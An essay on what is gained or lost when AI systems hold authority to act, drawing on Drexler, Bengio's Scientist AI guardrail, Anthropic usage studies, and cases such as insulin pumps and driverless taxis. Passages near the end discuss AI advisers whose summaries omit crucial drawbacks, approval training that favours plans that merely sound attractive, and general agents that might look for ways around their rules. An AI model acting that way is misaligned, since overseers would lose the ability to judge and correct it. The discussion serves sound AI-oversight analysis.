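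Zuojun Xu and colleagues reported the first results in patients with the disease in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. They gave 71 people one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, mainly to study safety. Patients on the highest daily dose could then breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than before, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. The groups were small, so this is encouraging but weak evidence that the drug works. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced that the first patient had received a dose in a larger, Phase 3 trial. The trial's lead investigator expected approval to take three or four more years if all went well.

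Human trials take far longer than running Lean, but regulators would also require them for a molecule that a chemist had thought of. The trials therefore reduce the value of an AI system with authority, U, as much as that of a restricted one, R. Withholding authority from the design software costs its owner only what they could have saved by letting it act, for example by running laboratory robots without supervision. It would cost more if AI became so good at predicting a drug's effects that doctors learned little from trials.

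### Designs for AI without standing authority

Several researchers have proposed building AI around work of this sort. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described advanced AI as a collection of services. Each service has limited time and computing power to do a bounded task, such as designing a circuit or looking for faults in another service's design, and it stops once it delivers the result. Services can also help develop better services, so Drexler thought the collection could eventually do anything a single superintelligent agent could, without any one system pursuing long-term goals of its own.

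Critics objected that a single agent that understood a whole project would outperform a chain of separate services. Drexler answered that anyone able to build such an agent could use the same techniques to improve the services, so people would not have to face the agent with inferior tools. Events have so far favoured the critics in one respect, since general-purpose models now do much of the work that might have gone to specialised systems. But a general model can still do bounded jobs, as Claude Mythos Preview did with HAWK. Drexler's bounds limit how far a task extends, but they do not rule out authority, since a service could steer a car. Someone must decide separately which services may act.

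Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, would remove more. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goals in the world and only explains and predicts. One part of it generates theories that could account for the data and gives each a probability, with a preference for simpler theories. Another part answers questions by averaging over them. For a possible answer y, data D and theories T:

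P(y | D) = sum over T of P(T | D) × P(y | T)

Suppose someone asks whether a new chemical process will explode. One theory has a 90% probability of being true and implies a 1% chance of an explosion. Another has a 10% probability and implies a 60% chance. Scientist AI would use both theories and answer 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%, whereas a system that used only the likelier theory would answer 1%. Scientist AI would also treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, and separately estimate how likely it is to be true. An ordinary language model learns to imitate the writer, who may have had reasons to mislead.

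Tallinn's objection to Karnofsky also applies here, since a simple program could carry out Scientist AI's answers. Bengio and colleagues accept this and say safeguards and laws would have to prevent it. They also suggest using the system as a guardrail that estimates the chance that another agent's proposed action will do harm and blocks the action if the chance is too high. With a limit of 5%, it would stop the chemical process. This use goes beyond advice, because the agent it checks has authority and people's safety depends on the estimates. Nobody can compute the sum over every plausible theory, so Scientist AI would have to learn an approximation, and an error in the approximation could let a harmful action through.

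Scientist AI also lacks agency, which may limit its usefulness more than its lack of authority does. The copies of Claude that broke HAWK ran experiments, abandoned ideas and corrected each other. Bengio and colleagues would let their system propose the most informative experiments for people to run. Relying on people may make little difference in a drug trial, but a search that involves thousands of small calculations would slow down badly if a person had to start each one.

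Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, argues in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the great danger comes from AI systems with high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence all at once. He wants governments to cap the computing power used to train and run AI, and to impose the strictest legal liability on developers who combine the three. Developers could still build powerful tools that lack at least one of the three.

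Aguirre argues that tools can provide most of what people want from AI, including medical progress. This is his reply to the objection that people would lose the cures and discoveries that more autonomous systems might bring. Rentosertib supports his argument, since software for finding targets and designing molecules needs little autonomy. HAWK weakens it, because a general, highly capable model worked for long stretches with little supervision, which is at least close to the combination he wants to prevent. That model held no outside authority, so a rule about authority would have allowed the project more clearly than a rule about autonomy.

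### Work that an answer cannot finish

All these examples produce something a person can use later. Much other work does not, because its value lies in speed or in getting the job done, as Gwern argued. For example, balancing a power grid requires adjustments from second to second, and weeding a field requires removing the weeds.

Even an easy check can become impractical when there are too many outputs to review. Suppose an AI system resolves 50,000 customer requests a day and a person needs one minute to approve each answer. Checking them all would take about 833 hours, or the full working day of 104 people. The company might pay people to check large refunds, but it would hardly pay them to check answers about opening hours.

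Other answers are hard to check individually. A company may not learn for years whether advice on its strategy was good. Even in cryptography, some results are much harder to check than others. Besides the attack on HAWK, Claude Mythos Preview improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used method of encrypting data. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, but it requires encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, so nobody can run it to see whether it works.

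The model took about a week to find the AES attack, at a cost similar to HAWK's. Two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves it was correct. They were not cryptographers, so specialists might have been quicker. At their pace, a laboratory whose model produced one such result a week would need about eight people to check them full-time.

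## How much of AI's present use already involves handing over action?

Proofs, attacks on ciphers and drug candidates show that some valuable work needs no outside authority, but they are hand-picked cases. Usage data can show what people ask AI to do from day to day. The most detailed figures here come from Anthropic's studies of how its customers use Claude. They suggest that people already hand over a great deal of work, but that few of the actions AI takes for them are hard to undo.

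### Automation and augmentation

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people and Claude divide the work between them. For each report, Claude itself reads samples of transcripts from the chat service Claude.ai. Since the September 2025 report, it has also read transcripts from the API, a connection through which a company's own software sends requests to the model. Claude looks for five patterns of use, which Anthropic puts into two groups:

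- Automation covers directive use, in which someone gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth, and feedback loops, in which Claude does the task and the user supplies corrections as needed.
- Augmentation covers learning, in which someone asks for information or an explanation, task iteration, in which the user and Claude work on something together, and validation, in which Claude comments on the user's own work.

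In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classed 77% of API transcripts as automation and 12% as augmentation. In the next report, Anthropic (2026) put automation in the API at about three-quarters. On Claude.ai the two shares were closer, and which one was larger changed twice.

| Data from | Automation on Claude.ai | Augmentation on Claude.ai | Automation in the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | No figure |
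| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 77% |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | About 75% |

The recent changes in automation's share of Claude.ai use may mean little, because between reports Anthropic changed the model that classifies the transcripts. When Anthropic also ran the August transcripts through an older model, automation's share was 45% instead of 49%. That difference is as large as the apparent fall from August to November.

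In its March 2026 report, which uses February data, Anthropic describes a slight rise in augmentation in both sources and a sharp fall in automation in the API. The changes can differ in size because some transcripts fit neither group. The fall in automation doesn't show that businesses were handing over less. By then, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, had grown to a large share of API traffic. It splits a programming job into many small requests that Claude classifies separately, so the automation share could fall even while agents did more.

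Automating a task is also different from holding authority, let alone critical authority. Anthropic gives the example of asking Claude to translate a paragraph into French. This counts as automation because one request finishes the job, but Claude has few decisions to make. If the user reads the translation and then decides what to do with it, Claude has no authority outside the conversation.

For some business uses in the November data, it is unclear whether Claude was given authority to act. About one API transcript in 200 involved writing personalised sales emails to companies, and about one in 400 involved building or maintaining systems that process invoices. Claude can do this work without being able to send the emails or access the bank. But Anthropic notes that API output often goes straight to customers or into other software. A reply that appears on a company's website before any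 employee reads it does involve some authority, though usually not much. The share of API use that involves critical authority is probably far below 77%, but the Index doesn't measure how far.

Trends are hard to interpret for the same reason. Anthropic reported in March that the share of API traffic from "automated trading & market ops" had at least doubled in three months. The activities it lists in this category include monitoring markets, proposing investments and informing traders, all of which leave the trade to somebody else, so the increase may not mean that Claude was doing more buying and selling.

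For the June 2026 report, Anthropic also had Claude rate, from 1 to 5, how much it decided for itself. For 26 of 31 kinds of output, the rating was higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the average gap arose because people delegated the same tasks more fully in Claude Code. For example, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session took one prompt. A gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same class of model, which supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is partly a design decision. The gap is only weak evidence about authority, since someone still has to publish the blog post.

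The June data also give some support to the value claim. In work conversations linked to the best-paid third of occupations, Claude produced 1.34 times as much per turn as in those linked to the worst-paid third, but users also took 1.53 times as many turns. So people stayed involved in the work that was probably most valuable, at least in chat and Cowork.

### What agents do with their tools

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to measuring authority because it examines what agents do. It analyzes tool calls, which are single uses of a tool, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a message. The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 calls from API traffic in late 2025 and early 2026, and Claude judged each one from its context.

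About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. In 73% of the calls, a person appeared to be involved in some way. Only 0.8%, or roughly 8,000 calls, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and no other field accounted for more than a few per cent.

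The figures for human involvement are probably too high. When the researchers checked Claude's judgements, it was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved, but sometimes wrong when it judged that someone was. For instance, an agent that moderates messages handles text written by people who aren't supervising it. The figures could also miss some human involvement, because a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

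People were less involved in more complex tasks. Claude identified some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Complex tasks may also come more often from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom.

The 0.8% figure is a share of calls, and a long job contains many calls, so we can't infer from it how many jobs include an irreversible action. If every job consisted of 124 reversible steps, such as reading and editing files, followed by one email to a customer, only 0.8% of calls would be irreversible, but every job would include one. The share could also be 0.8% if the irreversible calls came from a few agents that send emails all day, in which case nearly all jobs would include none.

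A count of actions also misses permissions that an agent holds but hasn't used. An agent that spends the day reading invoices adds thousands of harmless calls to the sample, even if it also has the company's bank password and could empty the account.

Claude also scored the calls from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and the researchers averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Most groups scored low for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk and 3.2 for autonomy, while installing fixes on live web applications scored 3.6 and 4.8. Few groups scored high on both measures, and Anthropic thinks many of the riskiest were security tests.

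One group, agents making cryptocurrency trades for profit, scored 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. The low risk score may seem surprising, since Tomašev and colleagues give executing a financial trade as an example of an irreversible task. The trades may have been tiny or simulated, and Anthropic couldn't tell whether any of them took place. Because the scores are based on transcripts, they can't establish how much an agent could lose.

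### Approving less and interrupting more

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. People with about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops. Anthropic attributes the increase to people no longer approving every step and instead watching the work, ready to step in. It concludes that requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

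The rise in interruptions suggests that experienced users are paying attention, but it is weaker evidence that they would prevent serious harm. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much. An interruption also comes too late if the damaging action has already finished, which matters much more for a payment than for an edit to a file with a saved earlier version.

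In 7% of interruptions, people stopped Claude because they wanted to take the next step themselves, such as testing or releasing the software. These users handed over the programming but kept the step that had consequences beyond it. Claude stopped on its own more often than people interrupted it. In about 11% of its own stops, Claude asked for approval before acting, and in 12% it requested missing passwords or other access.

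### The deployment overhang

Anthropic argues from its data that models can handle more autonomy than people give them in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the model Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Yet the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

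These numbers measure different things, as Anthropic acknowledges. METR's five hours is the time a person would need to do the work, and Claude might do it in far less. METR's tests also have no real consequences and give Claude nobody to ask for help.

Changes over time are better evidence. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly rather than jumping when new models came out, which suggests that people were also learning to trust models they already had. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled from August to December, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, perhaps because many new users had joined.

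Users may be right to hold back despite the overhang, because somebody has to find the failures of a model that succeeds only half the time. But if they hold back partly out of unfamiliarity, they could hand over much more without any improvement in the models. This weakens the stability claim, because a limit that people keep out of habit may disappear as their habits change. Practice has already changed at Anthropic, where by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026).

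### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. The study distinguished planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished) from execution decisions (such as which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run).

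On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. Claude took about ten actions per prompt overall, about eight when people made most of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

This division of labour resembles Bostrom's genie, a system that carries out a person's orders, but it does not guarantee that people keep the most important decisions. For example, a programmer may decide to tidy up a database and let Claude choose the command, which determines whether the customer records are deleted. Counting decisions gives that choice the same weight as choosing a variable's name.

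Delegation also increased with the user's knowledge of the subject. A prompt led to about five actions in novices' sessions and 12 in experts'. Experts' sessions reached a success verified by evidence, such as a passed test, more than twice as often. This is mildly reassuring, since the people who handed over the most work at a time were the best able to judge it.

Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software rose from 14% to 21%. Operating software includes releasing it, changing its settings and monitoring running systems. Some of that work affects programs that other people use, so AI's authority beyond the user's own work may have grown too. The study leaves out sessions that ran without a user present, where people probably decide least. Anthropic calls these sessions a substantial share of activity.

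### Evidence from companies and other surveys

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on 66 interviews at 58 companies. The most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs and workplaces around it. Few companies described layoffs, but many were hiring less. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the researchers chose the companies for variety from among Anthropic's American customers, so the results don't represent the whole economy.

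Reorganising work around AI doesn't have to give it more authority. A law firm might have AI draft every contract and move its junior lawyers from drafting to checking. But reorganisation can make authority expensive to take back. If an accounts department lets AI make its payments and stops replacing the clerks who leave, it can't easily return to having people make them, and withdrawing the AI's authority may cost much more than never granting it would have.

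MIT's *Humans in the Loop* (2026) reports partly similar findings, based on interviews and workshops with more than fifty companies over three years rather than on one developer's customers. Companies commonly used AI to speed up tedious bottlenecks and to combine what several experts might say so that one person could take on a whole project. Combining expert knowledge is advisory work, but speeding up a bottleneck may require authority, depending on whether the bottleneck lies in producing something or approving it.

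Other surveys give even less information about authority. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57% of organisations said they used agents for work with several stages, and 16% for processes that cross teams or run from end to end. Such work can still require a person's approval at the end. Pan and colleagues, whose 2025 survey of practitioners Anthropic cites, found that deployed agents tended to be simple and supervised by people. That agrees with Anthropic's figures, although both surveys predate the latest models.

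Official statistics cover more firms but in less detail. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in early August 2025, when it was about one in four in the information sector. The survey counts a firm that asks AI for advice the same as one that lets it run a warehouse. Most American firms had not yet done either in 2025, so early users' habits may be a poor guide to what the rest will do.

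### What a usage share leaves out

None of these figures measures how much value people would lose if they withdrew authority from AI. Imagine two companies whose agents each make 1,000 tool calls a day, of which eight, or 0.8%, are irreversible. In one company, those eight calls release payments to suppliers. If the company takes away the agent's access to the bank, an employee spends a few minutes releasing the payments and little else changes. In the other company, the eight calls are trades that are profitable only if the agent makes them within a second, so requiring an employee's approval would destroy nearly all the value of the agent's work.

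Data on waiting have the same limitation. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents waiting for people cause 80% of the delays in Claude sessions, but a delay does little harm if nobody needs the result yet.

Widespread delegation also does not prove that delegation is worth its risks, since a company has little reason to count harm to anyone else. Some users may have kept a product's default settings without weighing the risks. Measuring what authority adds requires giving the same system the same work twice, once with permission to act and once without.

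## What is gained when the same system moves from advising to controlling?

Some of the cases below come close to comparing the same system with and without authority, because they involve physical processes whose results engineers and doctors already measure. None is a perfect comparison, but they suggest that giving the system control adds real value, much of it from sparing people work they can't or won't keep doing.

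### Cooling a data centre

Google cools its data centres with pumps, chillers and cooling towers whose interactions are hard to predict. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes neural networks that learned from sensor records to recommend better settings. Some networks predicted energy efficiency, while others predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to check that a recommendation would keep the building within its limits. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out. In tests on a live data centre, this cut the energy used for cooling by 40%.

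By 2018 Google had let the AI control the cooling directly at several sites. It did so because operators found the AI's recommendations useful but too laborious to carry out, according to *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). The new system takes a reading every five minutes, or 288 times a day. If an operator needed two minutes to check and enter each set of changes, the work would take 9.6 hours a day at every site.

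Google kept several limits on the controller. It discards any action whose effects are too uncertain and checks the rest against limits the operators set. The site's own control system then checks the chosen action again before changing anything. Operators can take over at any time, and the older rule-based controls then resume. Google also confined the AI to a narrower range of settings than it might have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

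The controller saved 12% at launch and about 30% nine months later, compared with the 40% reported for the adviser. These figures measure different things. The 40% refers to all the energy used for cooling in a test at one data centre, while the 30% refers to energy per unit of cooling, compared with past performance. Neither report compares advice and control at the same site over the same period. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) also notes that other researchers criticised the 40% claim because it lacked peer review and nobody could reproduce it. So there is little evidence that control saves more energy than advice that people follow faithfully. There is better evidence that operators did not want to keep following the advice by hand, since they asked for something easier.

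Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) describe a later, more careful test in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They alternated daily between a similar AI and the ordinary rule-based controller, for three months at a university and three months at a commercial complex. They ignored the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. The AI used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Both controllers were automatic, so these savings came from better decisions and don't show what is gained by removing a person.

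The same test supports Gwern's argument that systems learn by acting. The rule-based controller had nearly always chosen the same settings, so a model trained on its records tended to ignore them when predicting energy use. The days when the AI was in control produced much more varied data. The AI's savings grew during the test, although software fixes and cooler weather may also have helped. An advisory system could collect the same data only if somebody tried its suggestions every five minutes.

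*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization* reports that learned controllers have since saved 14–21% in a working data centre. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still treats Luo and colleagues' results in commercial buildings as two field experiments, well short of a broad rollout.

### Delivering insulin

People with type 1 diabetes have to replace the insulin their bodies no longer make. Too little damages their organs over the years, and too much can make them lose consciousness within hours. Many wear a sensor that measures their blood sugar and a pump that delivers insulin, and decide for themselves how much the pump should give. In a closed-loop system, a program reads the sensor and adjusts the dose.

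Brown, Kovatchev and Beck (2019) led a 26-week trial that randomly assigned 168 people, aged 14 to 71, to use either a closed loop or a sensor with which they made their own decisions. The 112 people with the closed loop spent 71% of their time in the target range of blood sugar during the trial, up from 61% before it. The other 56 stayed at 59%. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar, though one person with the closed loop developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little insulin.

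The difference was greatest at 5 a.m., when the median user's blood sugar was in range 89% of the time with the closed loop and 62% without it. This is probably only partly because people can't act on advice while asleep, since the program also aimed for lower blood sugar late at night. *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, which pooled seven trials of the same system, found an overall gain of 11.75 percentage points in time in range, with a similar effect by day and by night.

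People in the comparison group could see their sensor readings but not the program's recommended doses, so the trial measured the combined value of the program and its authority. Trials of advice alone have had mixed results. *Utility and precision evidence of technology in the treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes one trial with 80 people in which dosing advice did not significantly improve time in range, and another with 122 people in which software adjusted insulin about as well as physicians did.

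*A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses in adults*, a more recent trial, was more encouraging. In it, 84 people used either an app that recommended new doses each week or a simple dose calculator. After 12 weeks, the app had lowered HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, by 0.40 points more than the calculator. The closed loop in Brown and colleagues' trial lowered it by 0.33 points more than its comparison. The app's users started with much higher blood sugar and so had more room to improve, so we can't use the two figures to rank advice against control. The results suggest that advice can be valuable for decisions that people revisit once a week. A closed loop can add more when the right dose changes within minutes.

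Doctors have since extended closed loops to type 2 diabetes. *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues, 2025) found a gain of 14 percentage points in time in range among 319 adults over 13 weeks. In its 2026 standards of care, the American Diabetes Association calls automated delivery "the preferred insulin delivery system" for everyone with type 1 diabetes and some people with type 2 (Close Concerns, *ADA publishes 2026 Standards of Care*).

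Most of these systems still need users to tell them about meals and exercise, as Isaacs (2026) explains in *Diabetes Dialogue*. The user no longer approves each dose but still supplies information that the sensor can't detect in time. To measure the value of that information, Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2026), in *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement*, randomly assigned 73 users of the same system to keep announcing meals or to stop. Those who stopped spent 2.2 percentage points less time in range, with a margin of error from 6.2 points less to 1.7 points more.

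The loss was larger in a small test of a newer program. Bellini (2026), in *Diabetes Dialogue*, reports that 24 adults had their glucose in range 82.3% of the time when they announced every meal and 73.8% when they announced none, a difference of about two hours a day. Their diabetes was already well controlled, so others might do worse. Still, a mode that needs no meal information received European approval for type 1 diabetes in January 2026.

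### Screening for eye disease

Diabetes can also damage the retina. Regular screening prevents most of the resulting blindness, but there are too few eye specialists and many patients never see one. In April 2018 American regulators authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to make a diagnosis without a doctor reviewing the image at the time. It examines retinal photographs and reports whether the patient should see a specialist. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, it detected 87.2% of cases in a trial with 900 patients and cleared 90.7% of people without the disease.

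The value of such a system depends heavily on whether somebody has to check its results. Suppose it screens 1,000 people, of whom 100 have the disease. It will refer about 87 of them, along with 84 healthy people, and clear the other 829. If the clinic acts on these results, a specialist sees 171 patients, whereas confirming every result would mean reading all 1,000 sets of photographs. But without that check, about 13 people with the disease go home believing they are well, though a later screening may catch it.

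In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023) randomly chose whether a specialist clinic in Bangladesh would use autonomous AI on each of 105 days. Each specialist completed 1.59 patient visits an hour with the AI, compared with 1.14 without it, a gain of 40%. Abramoff founded the company that makes the system. The trial had no days on which a doctor checked the AI's readings, so it doesn't show how much of the gain would have remained with that check.

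Some of the benefit comes from giving a result on the spot. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) found that every young patient offered the AI examination during a diabetes appointment completed it, while only 22% of those referred to an eye clinic went. A specialist in the room might have done as well, but few diabetes clinics have one. IDx-DR's maker says that more than 1,000 clinics now use the system. The company also accepts liability for the readings, which gives it a reason to care about mistakes whose consequences would otherwise fall on patients and doctors.

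### Driving with and without a driver

Driver assistance can steer and brake, which gives the software some authority, but a person still has to watch the road for the whole journey and take over when necessary. A taxi company with 100 such cars on the road therefore needs 100 drivers, even if they hardly ever touch the wheel. If the cars can drive themselves and one person can help 20 of them remotely, the company needs five people. The company gets most of the saving only when the driver leaves the car. This is an extreme case of the slow human step in Amdahl's law.

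Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week by spring 2025. Its cars work only within areas it has chosen and tested. Remote staff can give a car information about a confusing scene, and a car that can't continue safely is supposed to stop or pull over.

Waymo's own researchers studied 56.7 million driverless miles up to January 2025 and found about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. The study doesn't show whether the same cars would be even safer with an attentive person at the wheel, or whether anyone could stay attentive through thousands of uneventful miles.

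A fallback can itself be dangerous. In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a collision, and dragged her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company recalled the software in all 950 of its cars.

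### From a chiller to a general-purpose agent

The four kinds of system have a good deal in common, but the eye reader lacks one feature that the others share.

| System | How soon a mistake shows | What the system can change | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling controller | Minutes to hours | Equipment settings | Rule-based control |
| Insulin pump | Minutes to hours | The dose of one drug | The user decides the dose |
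| Eye reader | Possibly years | Whether a patient is referred | A specialist examines the patient |
| Driverless taxi | Seconds | Steering and speed | Stop, pull over or ask remote staff |

Nobody finds out quickly whether the eye reader has missed a case, so its safety depends mainly on testing before use. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* makes the related point that removing clinicians from the process lets a clinic screen more people but loses their continual feedback.

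General-purpose agents lack more of these features. An agent with access to a company's email, code and accounts can take far more actions than a pump, and the company can't measure how well the agent is doing with a single number. There may also be no safe state to return to. If an agent stops halfway through moving customer records to a new database, the company may be worse off than if the agent had finished or never started.

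Even for chillers, people found it hard to write down the limits. Luo and colleagues' system had 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on their results. Building managers could easily recognise violations but struggled to list them all in advance, and some combinations of rules left the AI with no permitted action. The researchers also did not let the AI choose the order in which the chillers start, because the effects of that choice took weeks to appear. A company writing equivalent rules for a general agent would face a much longer list. It would also have to consider that the agent, unlike a program that chooses among a dozen equipment settings, might look for ways around the rules.

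Evidence for automated control may not carry over even between two types of diabetes. *Toward fully algorithmic care for type 1 diabetes* (Maaz, Maaz and colleagues, 2026) argues for automated insulin as the standard treatment in type 1. In type 2, where many patients are old and have several illnesses, it supports automating only specific tasks validated in trials and leaving the choice of other medicines to doctors. By the same reasoning, success with insulin justifies testing other narrow controllers but does little to justify putting a general agent in charge of a hospital.

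### Whether these controllers hold critical authority

An insulin pump has critical authority over the person who wears it, because a large overdose can kill before anyone notices. A driverless car has the same authority over its passengers and the people around it. When a system that reads eye images makes a mistake, there is usually time for another examination. A cooling controller could do expensive damage, but it is unlikely to do anything its owner can't repair as long as each site's own limits work.

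The risk also depends on how many machines run the same software. During Brown and colleagues' trial, the researchers found a software error that could stop a pump for several hours or make it deliver the wrong dose when it restarted. They suspended the program, and 33 people went back to deciding their own doses for up to four weeks. Nobody suffered serious harm. But an error in a program that runs a million pumps could endanger a million people at once, and so could anyone able to send a bad update to all the pumps. These controllers can do their jobs without the power to update other machines or widen their own limits.

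People have already given machines authority over individual lives in return for hours of better health or cheaper taxi rides. A rule against any AI authority that could kill someone would forbid the closed-loop insulin pump, which doctors now prefer. A rule against authority that could harm many people at once would allow the pump but stop its program from updating all the other pumps.

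## Is advice that nobody can check a form of authority?

People chose to give insulin pumps and driverless taxis their authority. An AI adviser can gain authority that nobody chose to give it, if the person who signs off on its advice has no way to judge it and so always follows it. Restricting AI to advice would then add little protection, even though a human would sign every decision.

### How an adviser comes to decide

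Suppose a bank uses an AI system to advise on 1,000 loan applications, and an employee decides each one. Without the system's advice, she would get 200 wrong. The system gets 50 wrong, including 20 that she would also get wrong. They therefore disagree on 210 applications, and the system is right on 180 of them.

The employee can improve on the system only by picking out cases where she is right and it is wrong. When they disagree, she is right one time in seven on average. She needs further evidence, such as a fact missing from the application, to raise that chance above one half. Without it, overruling the system loses the bank money on average, so her best policy is to accept every recommendation.

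She may also have personal reasons to agree. If she follows the system and the loan fails, she can blame the system, but if she overrules it, she has to defend her own judgement. Doctors may face a similar risk in court. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that a doctor who departs from an AI system's opinion is more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

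By this point the employee's decision depends only on the recommendation. The system has no formal authority, because a person decides on every loan. But in practice its advice has the same effect as acting itself would, as advice did for the doctor in Fudenberg and Liang's model.

The employee would still refuse an absurd recommendation, such as lending £50 million to a student. The system therefore decides only within the range of advice she would accept, and that range determines how much harm bad advice could do. If she questions every loan above £100,000 and approves the rest unread, a faulty or hostile system could lose the bank up to £100,000 on each loan.

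Navigation apps have this kind of influence over whole cities. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that an app can change traffic without controlling any traffic lights, because so many drivers follow its directions. Residents of Los Angeles, among others, have accused such apps of making their roads worse.

### What a summary can leave out

Karnofsky expected a tool to show people its plan and let them judge it. Stuart Armstrong answered in *Tools versus agents* that a powerful system's plan might consist of steps such as funding a particular laboratory, emailing a particular politician or typing a long sequence of commands. Nobody could tell from the steps what they would lead to, so people would have to rely on the system's summary, which might omit the drawback that mattered most to them.

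Suppose a company asks an AI system how to cut costs, and the system writes a summary recommending that all the company's parts come from one supplier, which would save 12%. An employee confirms the figure. But the summary omits that the supplier would then be able to halt the company's production at any time. Every sentence in the summary is true, so checking each one would not reveal the problem.

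A system that poorly predicts what its readers care about could make such an omission without any intent to deceive. Armstrong argues that training on human approval could make matters worse, because a system that scores its summaries by whether people will like them has an incentive to favour plans it can make sound attractive. People cannot correct this by comparing summaries, because they don't know what the summaries leave out. They could investigate a few plans in full, but Armstrong considers these spot checks a weak safeguard.

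One commenter objected that Armstrong assumed an opaque system, whereas developers could inspect the reasoning of a transparent one. Today's language models are closer to the opaque system Armstrong assumed. They can explain their answers, but *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) points out that a plausible explanation may not describe how the model reached the answer.

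### Weight of advice

Psychologists measure how far people follow advice by asking for an estimate, giving the advice, and then asking again:

weight of advice = (final answer − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a manager thinks a project will take 40 days, an AI system says 80, and she settles on 76. She has moved 36 days across the 40-day gap between the two estimates, so the advice has a weight of 36/40, or 0.9. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and 1 would mean she adopted it.

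The manager's weight of 0.9 may be exactly right. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) shows that someone who combines estimates according to their reliability and gives advice a weight w is treating the advice as w/(1 − w) times as precise as her own view. For a weight of 0.9, this ratio is nine. Precision is one divided by the square of the typical error, so the manager is right if the system's typical error is a third of hers, say 5 days against 15, and their errors are independent. A lower weight would then make her forecasts worse on average.

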